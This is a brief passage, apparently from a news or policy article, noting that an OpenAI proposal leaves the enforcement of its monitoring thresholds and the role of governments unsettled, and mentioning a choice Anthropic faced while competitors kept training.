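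OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have. Without enforcement, a developer that could not meet the monitoring requirement would face the choice Anthropic faced in February, while its competitors kept training.
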